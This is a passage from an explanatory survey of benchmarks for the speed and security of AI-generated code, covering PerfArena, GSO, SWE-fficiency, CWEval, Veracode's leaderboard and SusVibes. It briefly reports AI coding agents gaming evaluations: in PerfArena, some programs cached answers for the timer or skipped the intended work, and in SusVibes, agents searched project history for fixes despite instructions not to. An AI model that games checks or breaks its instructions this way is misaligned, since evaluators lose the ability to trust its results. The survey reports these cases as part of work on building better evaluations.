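The 6.11% is probably unfair to some of these benchmarks. Nearly two thirds of the tasks come from EffiBench, for which Le and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo's programs as the fast solutions. EffiBench's intended fast solution is the human reference, which no GPT-3.5 program beat in the benchmark's original measurements. For ENAMEL, Le and colleagues describe a task whose longest test input is a list of six numbers, while Qiu and colleagues describe inputs large enough to make 34 of HumanEval's references time out. The re-test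 also covers 164 ENAMEL tasks, the number in HumanEval, but ENAMEL has only 142. It looks as if the re-test ran ENAMEL's solutions on HumanEval's original tests, and it may have done something similar with EvalPerf, where the reported inputs are also small. If so, the low figures for these two benchmarks show how little ordinary correctness tests reveal about speed, and are weaker evidence about the benchmarks' own inputs.

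Stronger inputs also widened the gap between the models without changing their order. On the supplied tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the standard solution significantly on 9.8% of tasks, GPT-4o mini on 6.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 5.2%. On GPT-4o's tests the figures were 45.4%, 26.1% and 17.0%, so the gap between first and last grew from less than five percentage points to 28. Models that nearly tie on one of the older benchmarks may therefore differ greatly in speed.

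### PerfArena

PerfArena, from November 2026, avoids several of these faults. Rua and colleagues chose problems where the fast and slow solutions on LeetCode differed widely, and added ten heavier programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a long-running comparison of programming languages. Thirteen models each wrote one program per problem in each of seven languages (C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and TypeScript). Of the 9,919 attempts, 9,455 were correct.

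Every pair of models is compared on each problem and language that both solved, and the model whose program has the lower time wins. Differences smaller than the measurement noise, 1.7% on the LeetCode problems and 3.7% on the heavier ones, count as ties. A statistical model then gives each language model a strength, so that A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. The published win probability is a model's average chance of beating another model. Peak memory and energy use are compared the same way, and each has its own ranking.

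A win probability doesn't measure the size of the gap, so Rua and colleagues also divide one model's time by the other's on every shared task and take the geometric mean of the n ratios, which is the n-th root of their product. Being twice as slow on one task cancels being twice as fast on another. In the example with 99 slow tasks and one very fast one, the geometric mean of the speedups is about 0.53, which correctly ranks A behind.

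| Model | Win probability on time, LeetCode problems | Same, heavier programs | Cost per correct LeetCode solution | Cost per correct heavier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 72% | $0.011 | $0.039 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 63% | $0.015 | $0.049 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53% | 65% | $0.029 | $0.200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 60% | $0.027 | $0.186 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46% | 25% | $0.0009 | $0.0047 |
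| Grok 4.6 | 39% | 45% | $0.016 | $0.044 |

GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other model significantly beat on time, energy or memory. The gaps of 1.6 and 3.6 times mentioned earlier are between Astra and the slowest models, Grok 4.6 on the LeetCode problems and GPT-5.4 mini on the heavier ones. The smallest gaps were 1.14 and 1.2 times. Even Astra's LeetCode programs took on average 1.73 times as long as the fastest correct program that any of the 13 models wrote for the same problem and language.

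On the LeetCode problems, the leading model depended on the language. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in Python (63% to Astra's 62%) and more clearly in PHP (68% to 55%), and Astra led in the other five languages. Astra led or was statistically tied for the lead in every language, and Opus 5.5 in all but one. Models in the middle of the ranking changed position much more between languages. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked second in C++ and tenth in Python.

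Price did not reliably predict the speed of the code. Claude Fable 5.1 cost 2.6 times as much as Astra per correct LeetCode solution and GPT-5.5 cost 2.5 times as much, but neither wrote faster code than Astra. On the heavier programs, the more expensive models tended to write faster code, but mainly because the cheapest models' code was so slow. On these programs, GPT-5.6 Luna cost about an eighth as much as Astra, but its code took 2.76 times as long to run. Which model is cheaper overall depends on how often the program is run.

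The energy rankings were close to the time rankings, because a program that runs longer usually uses more energy. Peak memory did not distinguish the models on the LeetCode problems, where each won between 49% and 51% of its head-to-head comparisons. Rua and colleagues suspect that the language's supporting software takes up most of the memory on such small tasks.

Some programs ran fast because they avoided the intended work. A Python program by Claude Opus 5.5, meant to simulate the movement of planets, wrote and compiled a program in C, a much faster language, and ran 64 times as fast as the next fastest program. Four programs from other models were supposed to build large tree structures and count their parts, but calculated the counts with a formula instead. All five gave correct output. Rua and colleagues removed them from the speed rankings after reviewing every program that was at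 least twice as fast as the typical one for its task. The review missed most of the 31 programs that stored their answers after the first call and returned them when the timer called again. Removing these programs barely changed the rankings.

Like EffiBench and Mercury, PerfArena may reward models for remembering published LeetCode solutions. Each model had only one attempt per problem and language, and all timings came from one computer with a two-core processor. On the heavier programs, ten problems are too few to separate many of the models. For example, GPT-5.4 mini has a win probability of 31% there but counts as statistically tied for the lead because it solved only 24 of the 70 tasks.

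### Speeding up whole projects

GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency test whether a coding agent can make some operation in an existing project faster without breaking anything. The agent's change is compared with the one the project's developers made. GSO has 102 tasks, with tests generated for the benchmark to show the effect of the developers' change. SWE-Perf has 140 tasks and times the projects' existing unit tests. SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks, each with a script that runs a typical workload.

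These benchmarks can only work if the developers' change, called the reference patch, makes the code measurably faster. Chen, Sun and colleagues checked this in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (July 2026) by replaying all 740 reference patches on four types of Google Cloud machine, three times on each. They counted a task as stable if it met its benchmark's own entry rule in all twelve replays. GSO's rule, for example, requires tests to run at least 1.2 times as fast after the change. Only 39 of GSO's tasks were stable, along with 11 of SWE-Perf's and 411 of SWE-fficiency's.

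Twelve passes out of twelve is a strict requirement, and GSO does better under a looser one, which is that the developers' patch beats the original code in every replay. GSO met it on 91 of 102 tasks and SWE-fficiency on 470 of 498, while SWE-Perf met it on only 48 of 140. SWE-Perf's timings were no noisier than the others', but its median reference patch cut the run time by only 0.03%, compared with 54% for GSO and 56% for SWE-fficiency. SWE-Perf times unit tests that were written to check behavior, and most of them probably spend little time in the code that the developers sped up.

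Chen and colleagues then looked at how the benchmarks turn results into rankings. GSO counts a task as a success if the agent's patch is correct and at least as fast as the developers', and the score is the percentage of successes. A patch that achieves 95% of the developers' speedup gets nothing. SWE-fficiency gives partial credit. It divides the agent's speedup by the developers' speedup to get a ratio, SR, and combines the ratios for N tasks in a harmonic mean:

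score = N / Σ (1 / SR), with any SR below 0.001 raised to 0.001

A task where the agent matches the developers adds 1 to the sum. A failed patch counts as no change to the code, so if the developers made the operation twice as fast, SR is 0.5 and the task adds 2. If they made it 1,000 times as fast, the task adds 1,000. An agent that failed only that task and matched the developers on the other 497 would score 498 / 1,497, or 0.33, instead of 1.

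Similarly, on the real leaderboard, the ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum for each of the eight submissions that Chen and colleagues examined. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task made up a third of the sum. All eight submissions used the OpenHands harness with different models, and all eight also appear on GSO's leaderboard. The two official rankings disagree on 9 of the 28 possible pairs. As an experiment, Chen and colleagues raised SWE-fficiency's floor from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the sum.

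| Model | Rank on GSO | Official rank on SWE-fficiency | Rank on SWE-fficiency with a floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Six of the eight models changed rank, although no patch or timing changed. The new order differs from GSO's on only 3 of the 28 pairs of models, so much of the apparent conflict between the two benchmarks came from the scoring rule. This doesn't show that 0.5 is the right floor. Someone who runs a large service may care most about the one operation that stayed 1,000 times slower than it could be, and the official rule suits that person. But a reader who takes the official ranking as a measure of typical performance would choose the wrong model.

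Taken together, ten public submissions from before May 2026 already left little room for improvement on GSO and SWE-fficiency. On 384 of the two benchmarks' 450 stable tasks, at least one submission was as fast as the developers' patch, and on all but one of the 450, at least one was faster than the original code. No single agent did this well. The tasks also leave out a hard part of the job, because an engineer with a slow application usually has to find the slow operation first, while the agent is often told which operation is slow or given a test that demonstrates it.

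## How is the security of generated code checked?

Unlike run time, security can't be measured directly. A program is secure if no attack on it succeeds, and nobody can try every attack. Researchers therefore check for particular weaknesses, and the number they find depends on their method as well as on the code.

### False positives and false negatives

A method produces a false positive when it reports a weakness that doesn't exist, and a false negative when it misses a real one. Suppose a share p of a model's programs are vulnerable, and the method misses a share m of those and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. Then

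reported rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

A method that misses 25% of vulnerable programs and flags 10% of safe ones understates the gap between models. If 40 of one model's 100 programs are vulnerable, the method flags an average of 30 of them plus 6 safe ones. The total of 36 is close to the true 40, although a sixth of the flagged programs are safe. If only 10 of a better model's 100 programs are vulnerable, the method flags an average of 7.5 of them plus 9 safe ones, or 16.5 in all. The measured gap is then 19.5 percentage points instead of 30.

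When m and f are the same for both models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − m − f. The better model still ranks first, but its lead looks smaller than it is. If the method makes more mistakes on one model's style of code than on the other's, the ranking can also be wrong.

### Pattern rules and data flow

The simplest static analyzers search a program's text for patterns. A rule that flags every database query assembled from pieces would catch program B in the shop example, but it would also flag a harmless program that builds its query from two fixed pieces of text.

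Data-flow analysis follows values through the program instead. The analyzer has lists of sources, where outside data enters (such as a web form), sinks, where that data could do harm (such as a database query), and functions that make data safe. It gives a warning when data can get from a source to a sink without passing through one of the safe functions. Joining two fixed pieces of text no longer triggers a warning, but mistakes or gaps in the lists lead to wrong results. For example, if the shop has its own function for cleaning names and it isn't on the list, the result is a false positive. The analyzer also needs the code for the whole route. If it has only the lookup function, it can't determine whether the names come from visitors or from the shop's own staff list.

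*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows that one CodeQL rule can both miss vulnerable code and flag secure code. The task is to redirect a visitor to an address that the visitor supplies, but only if the address belongs to a trusted site. A program that only checks whether the address contains `shop.com` would also accept `evil.com/shop.com`. The rule looks for three Python operations that programmers often use for such careless checks. It caught two vulnerable programs, missed two others that were only slightly different, and flagged one that was secure. The five programs were chosen as illustrations, so the results don't give an error rate, but they show that the verdict can depend on which of several equivalent operations a model uses.

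Analyzers also have trouble with code fragments. CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta, uses an automatic search to find vulnerable code in open-source projects. It then gives a model the lines preceding that code, or a summary of the function, and asks it to write the code. When Peng and colleagues ran CyberSecEval's own analyzer on the 1,916 samples that the benchmark treats as vulnerable, the analyzer flagged only 562 (29%). They attribute the low rate to the samples being incomplete, with syntax errors and missing dependencies. Some of the other 1,354 may never have been vulnerable. But if the analyzer is equally unreliable on the fragments that models write, it makes the models look safer than they are.

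Relying on one analyzer becomes riskier when developers use its warnings to improve their code. Kadam re-tested published techniques for making generated code more secure. The techniques reduced the number of warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

### Model checking

Model checking tries to cover all inputs at once, using logic. A state is a snapshot of a running program, consisting of its current position in the code and the value of every variable. Let I(s) mean that s is a possible starting state, T(s, s′) that the program can go from s to s′ in one step, and φ(s) that nothing has gone wrong in s. The tool then searches for states that satisfy

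I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A solution is a run of the program that reaches a fault within k states, and it includes the input that causes the fault. If there is no solution, no input can cause that kind of fault within k states.

*How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray et al., 2024) gives the example of a C program, written by GPT-4, that adds two numbers typed by the user. An ordinary C integer can be no larger than 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that gives −2,147,483,648. A unit test that adds 2 and 3 would not reveal this overflow, but a model checker finds it.

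The same study had nine language models write 331,000 small C programs, such as calculators and file handlers, from prompts that did not mention security. The researchers removed near-duplicates and ran a model checker called ESBMC on the remaining 310,531, for up to 500 seconds each. ESBMC found a fault in 62.07% of them and proved 8.27% free of the faults it can detect. It timed out on another 26.99% and failed on the rest.

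Results like these depend heavily on the checking tool's settings. In a trial on 1,000 programs, the tool found faults in between 25 and 519 of them, depending on the time limit and how it handled loops. An earlier study by the same group checked only one iteration of each loop and found faults in 51% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's programs. Without that limit, the figure for the same model was 65%, on a smaller set of programs.

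The undecided programs also make it hard to rank the models.

| Model | Fault found | Proved free of detectable faults | Undecided | Average lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 51.3% | 12.4% | 31.8% | 76 |
| Code Llama 13B | 52.7% | 15.5% | 29.5% | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.1% | 4.2% | 36.8% | 104 |
| Gemma 7B | 67.0% | 11.6% | 16.3% | 67 |

GPT-4o mini had the third-lowest share of faulty programs among the nine models, but the lowest share that the tool proved free of faults. It wrote the longest programs, which may have taken longer to check. Tihanyi and colleagues warn that a model can reduce its count of faults by writing shorter and simpler programs.

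Many of the faults would not help an attacker. The most common type, 38% of the total, is using a pointer (a memory address) that points to nothing, which usually just crashes the program. Another 28% are buffer overflows in a C function that reads what the user types. These are dangerous when a program reads text of any length into a fixed amount of space. But ESBMC also reported two in GPT-4's adding program, which reads only whole numbers. C stores each whole number in a fixed amount of space however much the user types, so nothing can overflow and the two reports look like false positives. Tihanyi and colleagues describe 62% as a minimum, but some of the programs may be in that group only because of false positives like these.

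Model checking also misses whole classes of weakness. Detecting SQL injection would require a mathematical model of how a database interprets text, and detecting cross-site scripting, an attack through web pages, would require a similar model of browsers. ESBMC has neither, so it could report no vulnerabilities in a C version of program B.

### Exploit tests

An exploit test checks only whether an attack succeeds, regardless of how the program is written. The two careless address checks that CodeQL missed would fail a test that sends a malicious address. Peng and colleagues' benchmark, CWEval, uses exploit tests in 119 tasks that span five programming languages and 31 CWEs. For SQL injection, the tests check whether the data is intact after the attack. For attacks that try to make a program hang, they check whether it finishes within a time limit. For memory faults in C, they use AddressSanitizer,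 a tool that reports when a running program touches memory it shouldn't.

Each CWEval task comes with two programs that pass the functional tests, one secure and one vulnerable. The vulnerable program must fail at least one security test, which shows that the weakness is real and the tests can detect it. The secure program must pass them all, which shows that a program can avoid the weakness and still do its job. Because CWEval runs both kinds of test on the same program, it can report the share of programs that are both correct and secure.

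But tests that detect one vulnerable program can miss another. A program E for the shop might paste names into its query as B does, but first delete the word OR wherever it appears in capitals. The attack from the shop example, `x') OR ('1'='1`, would then fail, but an attacker who typed `or` instead would get the whole customer list, because SQL ignores case in keywords. A tester could add the lower-case attack, but there would still be attacks that nobody had thought of. A model checker can rule out a fault for every input, but only if it can detect that kind of fault.

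False positives are rarer with exploit tests, because each reported weakness comes with an attack that worked. They can still happen when the evidence is indirect, such as when a slow but harmless program exceeds a time limit on a busy computer.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also read a program and decide whether it is secure. It needs no rules or test environment, and it can consider things that analyzers have no rules for, such as whether staff should see customers of other branches. But its verdict is unverified and may change if the question is repeated or reworded. Tihanyi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that language models had trouble detecting vulnerabilities on their own. They also cite a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo could fix faults efficiently once it received the model checker's output. Models have improved greatly since then, so the finding about detection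 is probably out of date. A model's verdict is more convincing if the model also has to write an attack, since researchers can run the attack to see whether it works.

### What the prompt measures

Whatever the oracle, the result depends on what researchers ask a model to write. Security benchmarks use tasks in which a mistake would be dangerous. According to Kadam, Pearce and colleagues found in 2021 that 40% of 1,689 programs Copilot wrote were vulnerable, but all of the programs were for high-risk scenarios, so the rate doesn't describe Copilot's code in general. In another study Kadam summarizes, Asare and colleagues recreated situations in which human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities in C and C++. Copilot repeated the original mistake more often than it wrote the corrected version, though less consistently than a human programmer would.

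The prompt also determines what a benchmark measures. A prompt that doesn't mention security tests the model's default behavior, which is what users get when they aren't thinking about attackers, while one that asks for secure code tests whether the model can write it on request. Some earlier benchmarks gave accidental hints by using words like "safe" and "unsafe" in variable names, and Peng and colleagues removed such clues from CWEval. A prompt can also leave out too much. If it doesn't say or imply that an address comes from a user, the model has no reason to distrust the address, and a careless answer may be reasonable.

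Peng and colleagues tested the effect of adding one sentence to the prompt that asked for secure code without vulnerabilities. The table shows how often a single attempt was both correct and secure.

| Model | No mention of security | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 44.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 35.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.6% | 36.9% |

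Llama's score fell because fewer of its programs worked. The largest gain was for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 50 attempts per task. The added sentence raised its chance of producing at least one correct and secure program from 60.5% to 72.6%. Reminding these models about security helped a little, so the lack of a reminder explains only a small part of their mistakes. When Tihanyi and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a version of the adding program without vulnerabilities, it added a check that the user had typed a number but left the integer overflow in place. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of a reminder. However, Kadam mentions a more recent result from SusVibes, a benchmark in which coding agents work on whole projects. Most of the working solutions were insecure even when the request included a hint about the vulnerability.

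### Veracode's leaderboard

Since July 2025, Veracode, a company that sells security software, has published the best-known series of scores for default behavior. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. Each task gives the model a function with a piece missing and a comment describing what the piece should do. In one task, for example, the missing code should fetch the database row that matches a user's ID. The model could write it safely, as program A does, or paste the ID into the query, as program B does. The prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode checks the result with its own static analyzer.

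Picking the right function usually prevents two of the flaws, SQL injection and weak cryptography (the use of encryption that attackers can break). Cross-site scripting happens when a program puts a visitor's text into a web page without neutralizing it, so that any code in the text runs in other visitors' browsers. Log injection happens when a program writes a visitor's text to a log file unfiltered, which lets an attacker add a fake entry by including a line break.

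The average pass rate in Veracode's tests was 55% across more than 100 models in 2025, and still 55% in the *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). The update concludes that nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known vulnerabilities, but that figure applies only to tasks that Veracode designed to have an insecure solution. In the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, the average was 56% across the more than 100 models that Veracode had tested, including 11 new ones. In October it rose to 62% for 18 models. Veracode (2026) described this as the first meaningful gain since the series began.

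It is hard to tell how much the models improved. The blogger Vonk (2026) noticed in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that the pass rates for the four flaws average about 50%, far below 62%. The spring and July editions have the same kind of gap, but it is smaller.

| Type of flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
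| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Average of the four | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Average that Veracode reported | 55% | 56% | 62% |

If each flaw has 20 of the 80 tasks, the last two rows should be nearly equal. They can't both describe the same 18 models in October. Even if those models had passed every cryptography and SQL injection task, they would need to pass 24% of the other tasks to average 62%, but the table gives 18% and 12.6% for those. The figures for each flaw may include older models that the 62% leaves out. In that case, the nearly constant 12 to 13% for log injection could hide progress by the newest models. Veracode hasn't explained the difference or published how it weights the results. Vonk also points out that the set of models changed between July and October, so the average could have risen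 simply because stronger models joined the list. The July average includes many older models, while the October one covers only the 18.

The best score on Veracode's 80 tasks has barely changed in a year. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol reached 73% in October 2026, which Veracode called a record, up from a previous high of 68%. But GPT-5 Mini had already scored 72% in Veracode's October 2025 update. The one-point difference is less than the 1.25 points that each task is worth. If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones Veracode could have written, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

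The low scores for log injection and cross-site scripting may also be partly due to the tasks. Veracode avoided variable names that made it obvious which data needs cleaning. It acknowledges that a model, which sees only one function, may not be able to tell which variables contain user input. A cautious programmer might clean everything, but someone working on a real project could look up where the data comes from.

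Veracode checks that each program compiles but not that it works, so program D would pass. The company examined a small sample by hand and found that very few programs were secure only because they failed to do the task. It says functional tests would be hard to write for tasks such as database queries, although CWEval includes functional tests for its own tasks.

The scores also depend on Veracode's analyzer, which follows data between functions but ignores the order of statements and which branch of the code runs. It can therefore warn about data that the program has already made safe. Veracode says the analyzer is highly accurate on the four flaws. It chose them partly for that reason, to avoid reviewing the results by hand, so the test excludes weaknesses that the analyzer handles less well. Veracode also left out flaws that can't be detected without knowledge of the particular application,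 such as which files a user may open.

Veracode also has a commercial interest in the results. As Vonk notes, the October post concludes that a mid-priced model combined with Veracode's scanner is safer than a top model whose code nobody checks. That may be true, but a leaderboard scored by the same scanner can't show whether it is, because any weakness the scanner misses counts as a pass.

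## How often is working code also secure?

To find out how often a model's code both works and resists attack, researchers have to run functional and security tests on the same programs, because unit tests don't include attacks and most security analyzers don't check whether a program works. Several benchmarks now do this, and their best published scores range from about 12% to about 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the benchmarks rather than between the models.

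### The correct-and-secure rate

The correct-and-secure rate is the share of generated programs that pass every functional test and every security test for their task. Benchmarks publish it under names such as func-sec@1 and secure-pass@1. To extend it to k attempts, researchers reuse the pass@k formula with a stricter count. If b of the n sampled programs pass both kinds of test, then

correct-and-secure@k = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

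and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a task. Six work, and three of those six also resist attack. At k = 1, the model scores 0.60 for working code and 0.30 for code that is also secure. At k = 5, it scores 1.00 for working code, because only four programs fail and any group of five must include one that works. Its score for code that is both correct and secure is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.30 to 0.08, although the programs are the same.

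The 0.92 is the chance that a group of five contains at least one correct and secure program. The user benefits only if they can tell which one it is. Unit tests can show which programs work, but few users have exploit tests for their own code. Someone who samples five programs and keeps one of the working ones at random gets a secure program only half the time, and taking more samples doesn't raise that rate.

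The choice of k, the number of attempts, can also change a ranking. On CWEval, the benchmark of paired functional and exploit tests from the previous section, Peng and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote correct and secure code in 46.7% of single attempts and Llama 3.1 405B in 36.2%. At k = 50, Llama was slightly ahead, 64.4% to 63.6%. GPT-4o led at both values of k, with 50.2% at k = 1 and 70.7% at k = 50. Its scores for working code, whether or not it was secure, were 80.8% and 93.5%. The gap between the two measures therefore narrowed only from 31 points to 23, probably because GPT-4o almost never wrote a secure program for some tasks.

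The correct-and-secure rate is easy to confuse with the share of working programs that are secure, which is a conditional score. With one attempt per task, they are related by

correct-and-secure rate = pass rate × share of working programs that are secure

If a model solves 90% of tasks and a third of its working programs are secure, its code is both correct and secure on 30% of tasks. A model that solves 40% of tasks, with three quarters of its working programs secure, has the same rate. Out of 100 tasks, the first model produces 60 programs that work but are vulnerable, and the second produces 10. The second model also writes 60 broken programs, but unit tests would catch most of those.

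### Functions and web back ends

Peng and colleagues kept CWEval's tasks easy so that most failures would be security failures. Each task gives the model a function's name, its input and output types, a description and usually some examples, with no hint about security. At k = 10, GPT-4o scored 90.7% on working code and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, scored 91.4%. On code that was both correct and secure, GPT-4o scored 65.3% and GPT-4o mini 60.3%, a five-point difference that a test of correctness alone would not have shown.

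Writing such tasks by hand is slow, so *SeCodePLT* starts from examples that people have checked and alters them automatically to produce many variants with the same underlying weakness. Its more than 5,900 samples are in Python, C, C++ and Java and cover 44 risk categories. They also test whether a model can find and repair vulnerabilities. The results are less certain than those from 5,900 unrelated tasks would be, because a model that fails on one example will probably fail on many of its variants.

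Running code for that many samples is hard, and security checks do not always use an attack. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, inspected the public scoring code of several benchmarks and found that SeCodePLT's Python evaluator uses a language model to judge some weaknesses against written rules. SeCodePLT's C, C++ and Java samples come with working attacks.

BaxBench has 392 larger tasks, each asking for the complete back end (the server side) of a web application. Security experts wrote attacks to test the resulting programs. For example, one task is to convert uploaded files into a ZIP archive, and the attacks try to read secrets from the server or overwrite its files. In the first published results, from 2025, OpenAI's o1 wrote working code most often, on 62% of tasks. *BaxBench* reports that, on average, attacks succeeded against around half of each model's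 working programs. If o1 matched that average, its code was both correct and secure on about 31% of tasks, or fewer if untested attacks would have worked.

### Programs written from a description alone

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) also removed the function names and types in *DUALGAUGE*. They rewrote 307 tasks from older security benchmarks as plain descriptions that never mention a programming language, then asked for each program in Python, C++ and JavaScript. Language models proposed functional and security tests for every description, and people checked and extended them.

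The programs have no fixed function name for a script to call, so a language model works out how to run each one. It can install missing packages or correct the way it starts the program, but it can't repair the program itself. Another language model, GPT-5 nano, decides whether each security test passed, based on the code, the attack, the required outcome and a trace of which lines ran.

The trace matters because an attack can fail by luck. Patir and colleagues show two programs that should serve files only from one folder. When an attacker asks for a file elsewhere, both return nothing, but the traces show that one rejected the request while the other tried to open the forbidden file and happened to fail. The judge assesses only whether the attack achieves its effect, not which defense the program uses. The trace showed one program listing a system directory even though its code looked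 safe. It used a standard Python function to put the folder's name in front of the requested path, but that function discards the folder when the request is a full path.

Patir and colleagues compared the judge with human verdicts on 307 cases. When the judge passed a program, people agreed 91% of the time, and it passed 89% of the programs that people passed. It did worst on SQL injection and code injection, but there were only five or six cases of each. To see whether the judge's errors could change the ranking, they rescored every model 2,000 times, simulating errors at the measured rates. The best model stayed first in at least 98.7% of these simulations.

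GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting had a correct-and-secure rate of 14.8% in Python, 8.4% in C++ and 8.0% in JavaScript. The other nine models that Patir and colleagues prompted directly did worse in Python, and none of the ten reached 15% in any language. Among coding agents using GPT-5.4, Codex reached 24.3% in Python and OpenHands reached 9.5%. Patir and colleagues found that over half of OpenHands' actions were steps such as listing directories, which are useless in an empty workspace.

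These rates are low largely because many of the programs don't work. GPT-5's Python programs passed the functional tests on only 38.6% of tasks. Patir and colleagues examined 15 functional failures from all the models and found that in 14 the form of the output was wrong, not the computation. A model might wrap the answer in extra formatting or build a command-line tool where the tests expected a web service. The task description often hadn't specified the form. In C++, 22 of 120 failed programs needed libraries that the test environment didn't have.

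Working code was only slightly more secure than broken code. About 38% of GPT-5's working Python programs passed all their security tests, compared with about 32% of those that didn't work. In nine of ten cases where a program mishandled untrusted input, it had a check, but the check missed the actual attack.

### Changes to existing projects

In SecRepoBench, agents complete missing code inside real projects, and tests check whether the code works and whether it is secure. In SusVibes, agents add whole features. Its 200 tasks come from open-source Python projects in which a human programmer added the feature and introduced a vulnerability that someone later fixed. The agent gets the feature request and the code from before the feature was added, and tests from the fix check whether the agent has introduced the same vulnerability.

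Zhao, who helped create the SusVibes benchmark, reports that the agent with the most working solutions solved 57% of tasks with working code but only 11.8% with code that was also secure, so 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable. Across all 12 combinations of agent and model, the average share of tasks solved with working and secure code was below 10%. Telling agents which type of weakness to avoid raised this share by about 3 points but lowered the share solved with working code by up to 7 points.

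Newer models leave a similar gap. Kadam found that current agents write working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks, compared with 45% for Zhao's agent. Both figures are shares of all tasks, so neither is directly comparable with the 79% figure, which has a different denominator. Neither share alone gives the number of secure solutions.

SusVibes draws on public projects whose fixes are also public. Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, runs a SusVibes leaderboard for commercial agents. The company's *Is AI Coding Safe* describes agents that searched a project's history for the fix despite instructions not to, and the company added a module to detect this. Its *Recall, Not Reasoning* covers a later audit, in which the most common confirmed form of cheating was recalling the fix from training data. The audit also found a few errors in the company's own security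 scoring, in both directions.

The tests may also favor particular solutions. Wu and colleagues inspected a SusVibes test for the web framework Django that checks whether the code calls a certain protective function. Code that provides the same protection another way could fail, much as the Pylint task in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct code with an unexpected function name. SusVibes' developers reviewed and revised tests to reduce this problem.

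SecureVibeBench covers C and C++, where memory errors are the main danger. It has 105 tasks from 41 projects, and the best agent solved 23.8% of the tasks correctly and securely, according to *The Reality Check Week*, a news roundup on NameOcean's company blog.

### One vulnerability at three scopes

Wu and colleagues' own benchmark, from October 2026, tests agents on each vulnerability with tasks of three sizes. It uses 150 vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 from Java applications that security experts wrote based on flaws in their companies' code. For the function task, the researchers remove the functions that contained the flaw (155 lines on average). For the file task they remove the whole files (1,782 lines), and for the repository task they remove much or all of the project's source code (4,120 lines). The agent rebuilds the missing code from a detailed specification that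 never mentions security.

The researchers took most of the public vulnerabilities from an existing collection. Many of the collection's tests searched the source code for certain words, so an agent could have passed by adding the right comment. Experts therefore rewrote the tests to attack the running program. They accepted a set of tests only if the functional tests passed on both the vulnerable and repaired versions, and the security test failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the repaired one. They also pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable program as comments, which don't affect how it runs, and required the security test to still fail.

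Six models each attempted all 450 tasks once, without internet access.

| Model | Working | Correct and secure | Share of working code that is secure | Vulnerabilities avoided at all three scopes, with working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
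| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

The top two models are two tasks apart, too small a gap to rank them. Kimi-K3 wrote working code most often but code that was both correct and secure least often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 had the same share of secure programs among those that worked, so DeepSeek's correct-and-secure rate is lower only because fewer of its programs worked. Each model's share is calculated over the tasks it got working, so the sets of tasks differ, but this has little effect here. On the 271 tasks that all six models got working, the shares ranged from 17.3% to 27.7%, almost the same as in the table.

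Models did better when the defense was part of writing careful code. Across all six models, 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks were correct and secure, compared with 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server fetch something it shouldn't, and 0.7% for exposure of private information. One task comes from LocalAI, software for running language models. The models must write code that fetches whatever an address points to, which can be a file on the server's disk. All six wrote code that followed the specification and read any file the user named, including the system's list of accounts. The real fix adds one check that the file is inside the permitted folder. The specification doesn't ask for this check, so a programmer would have to think about who might send the address.

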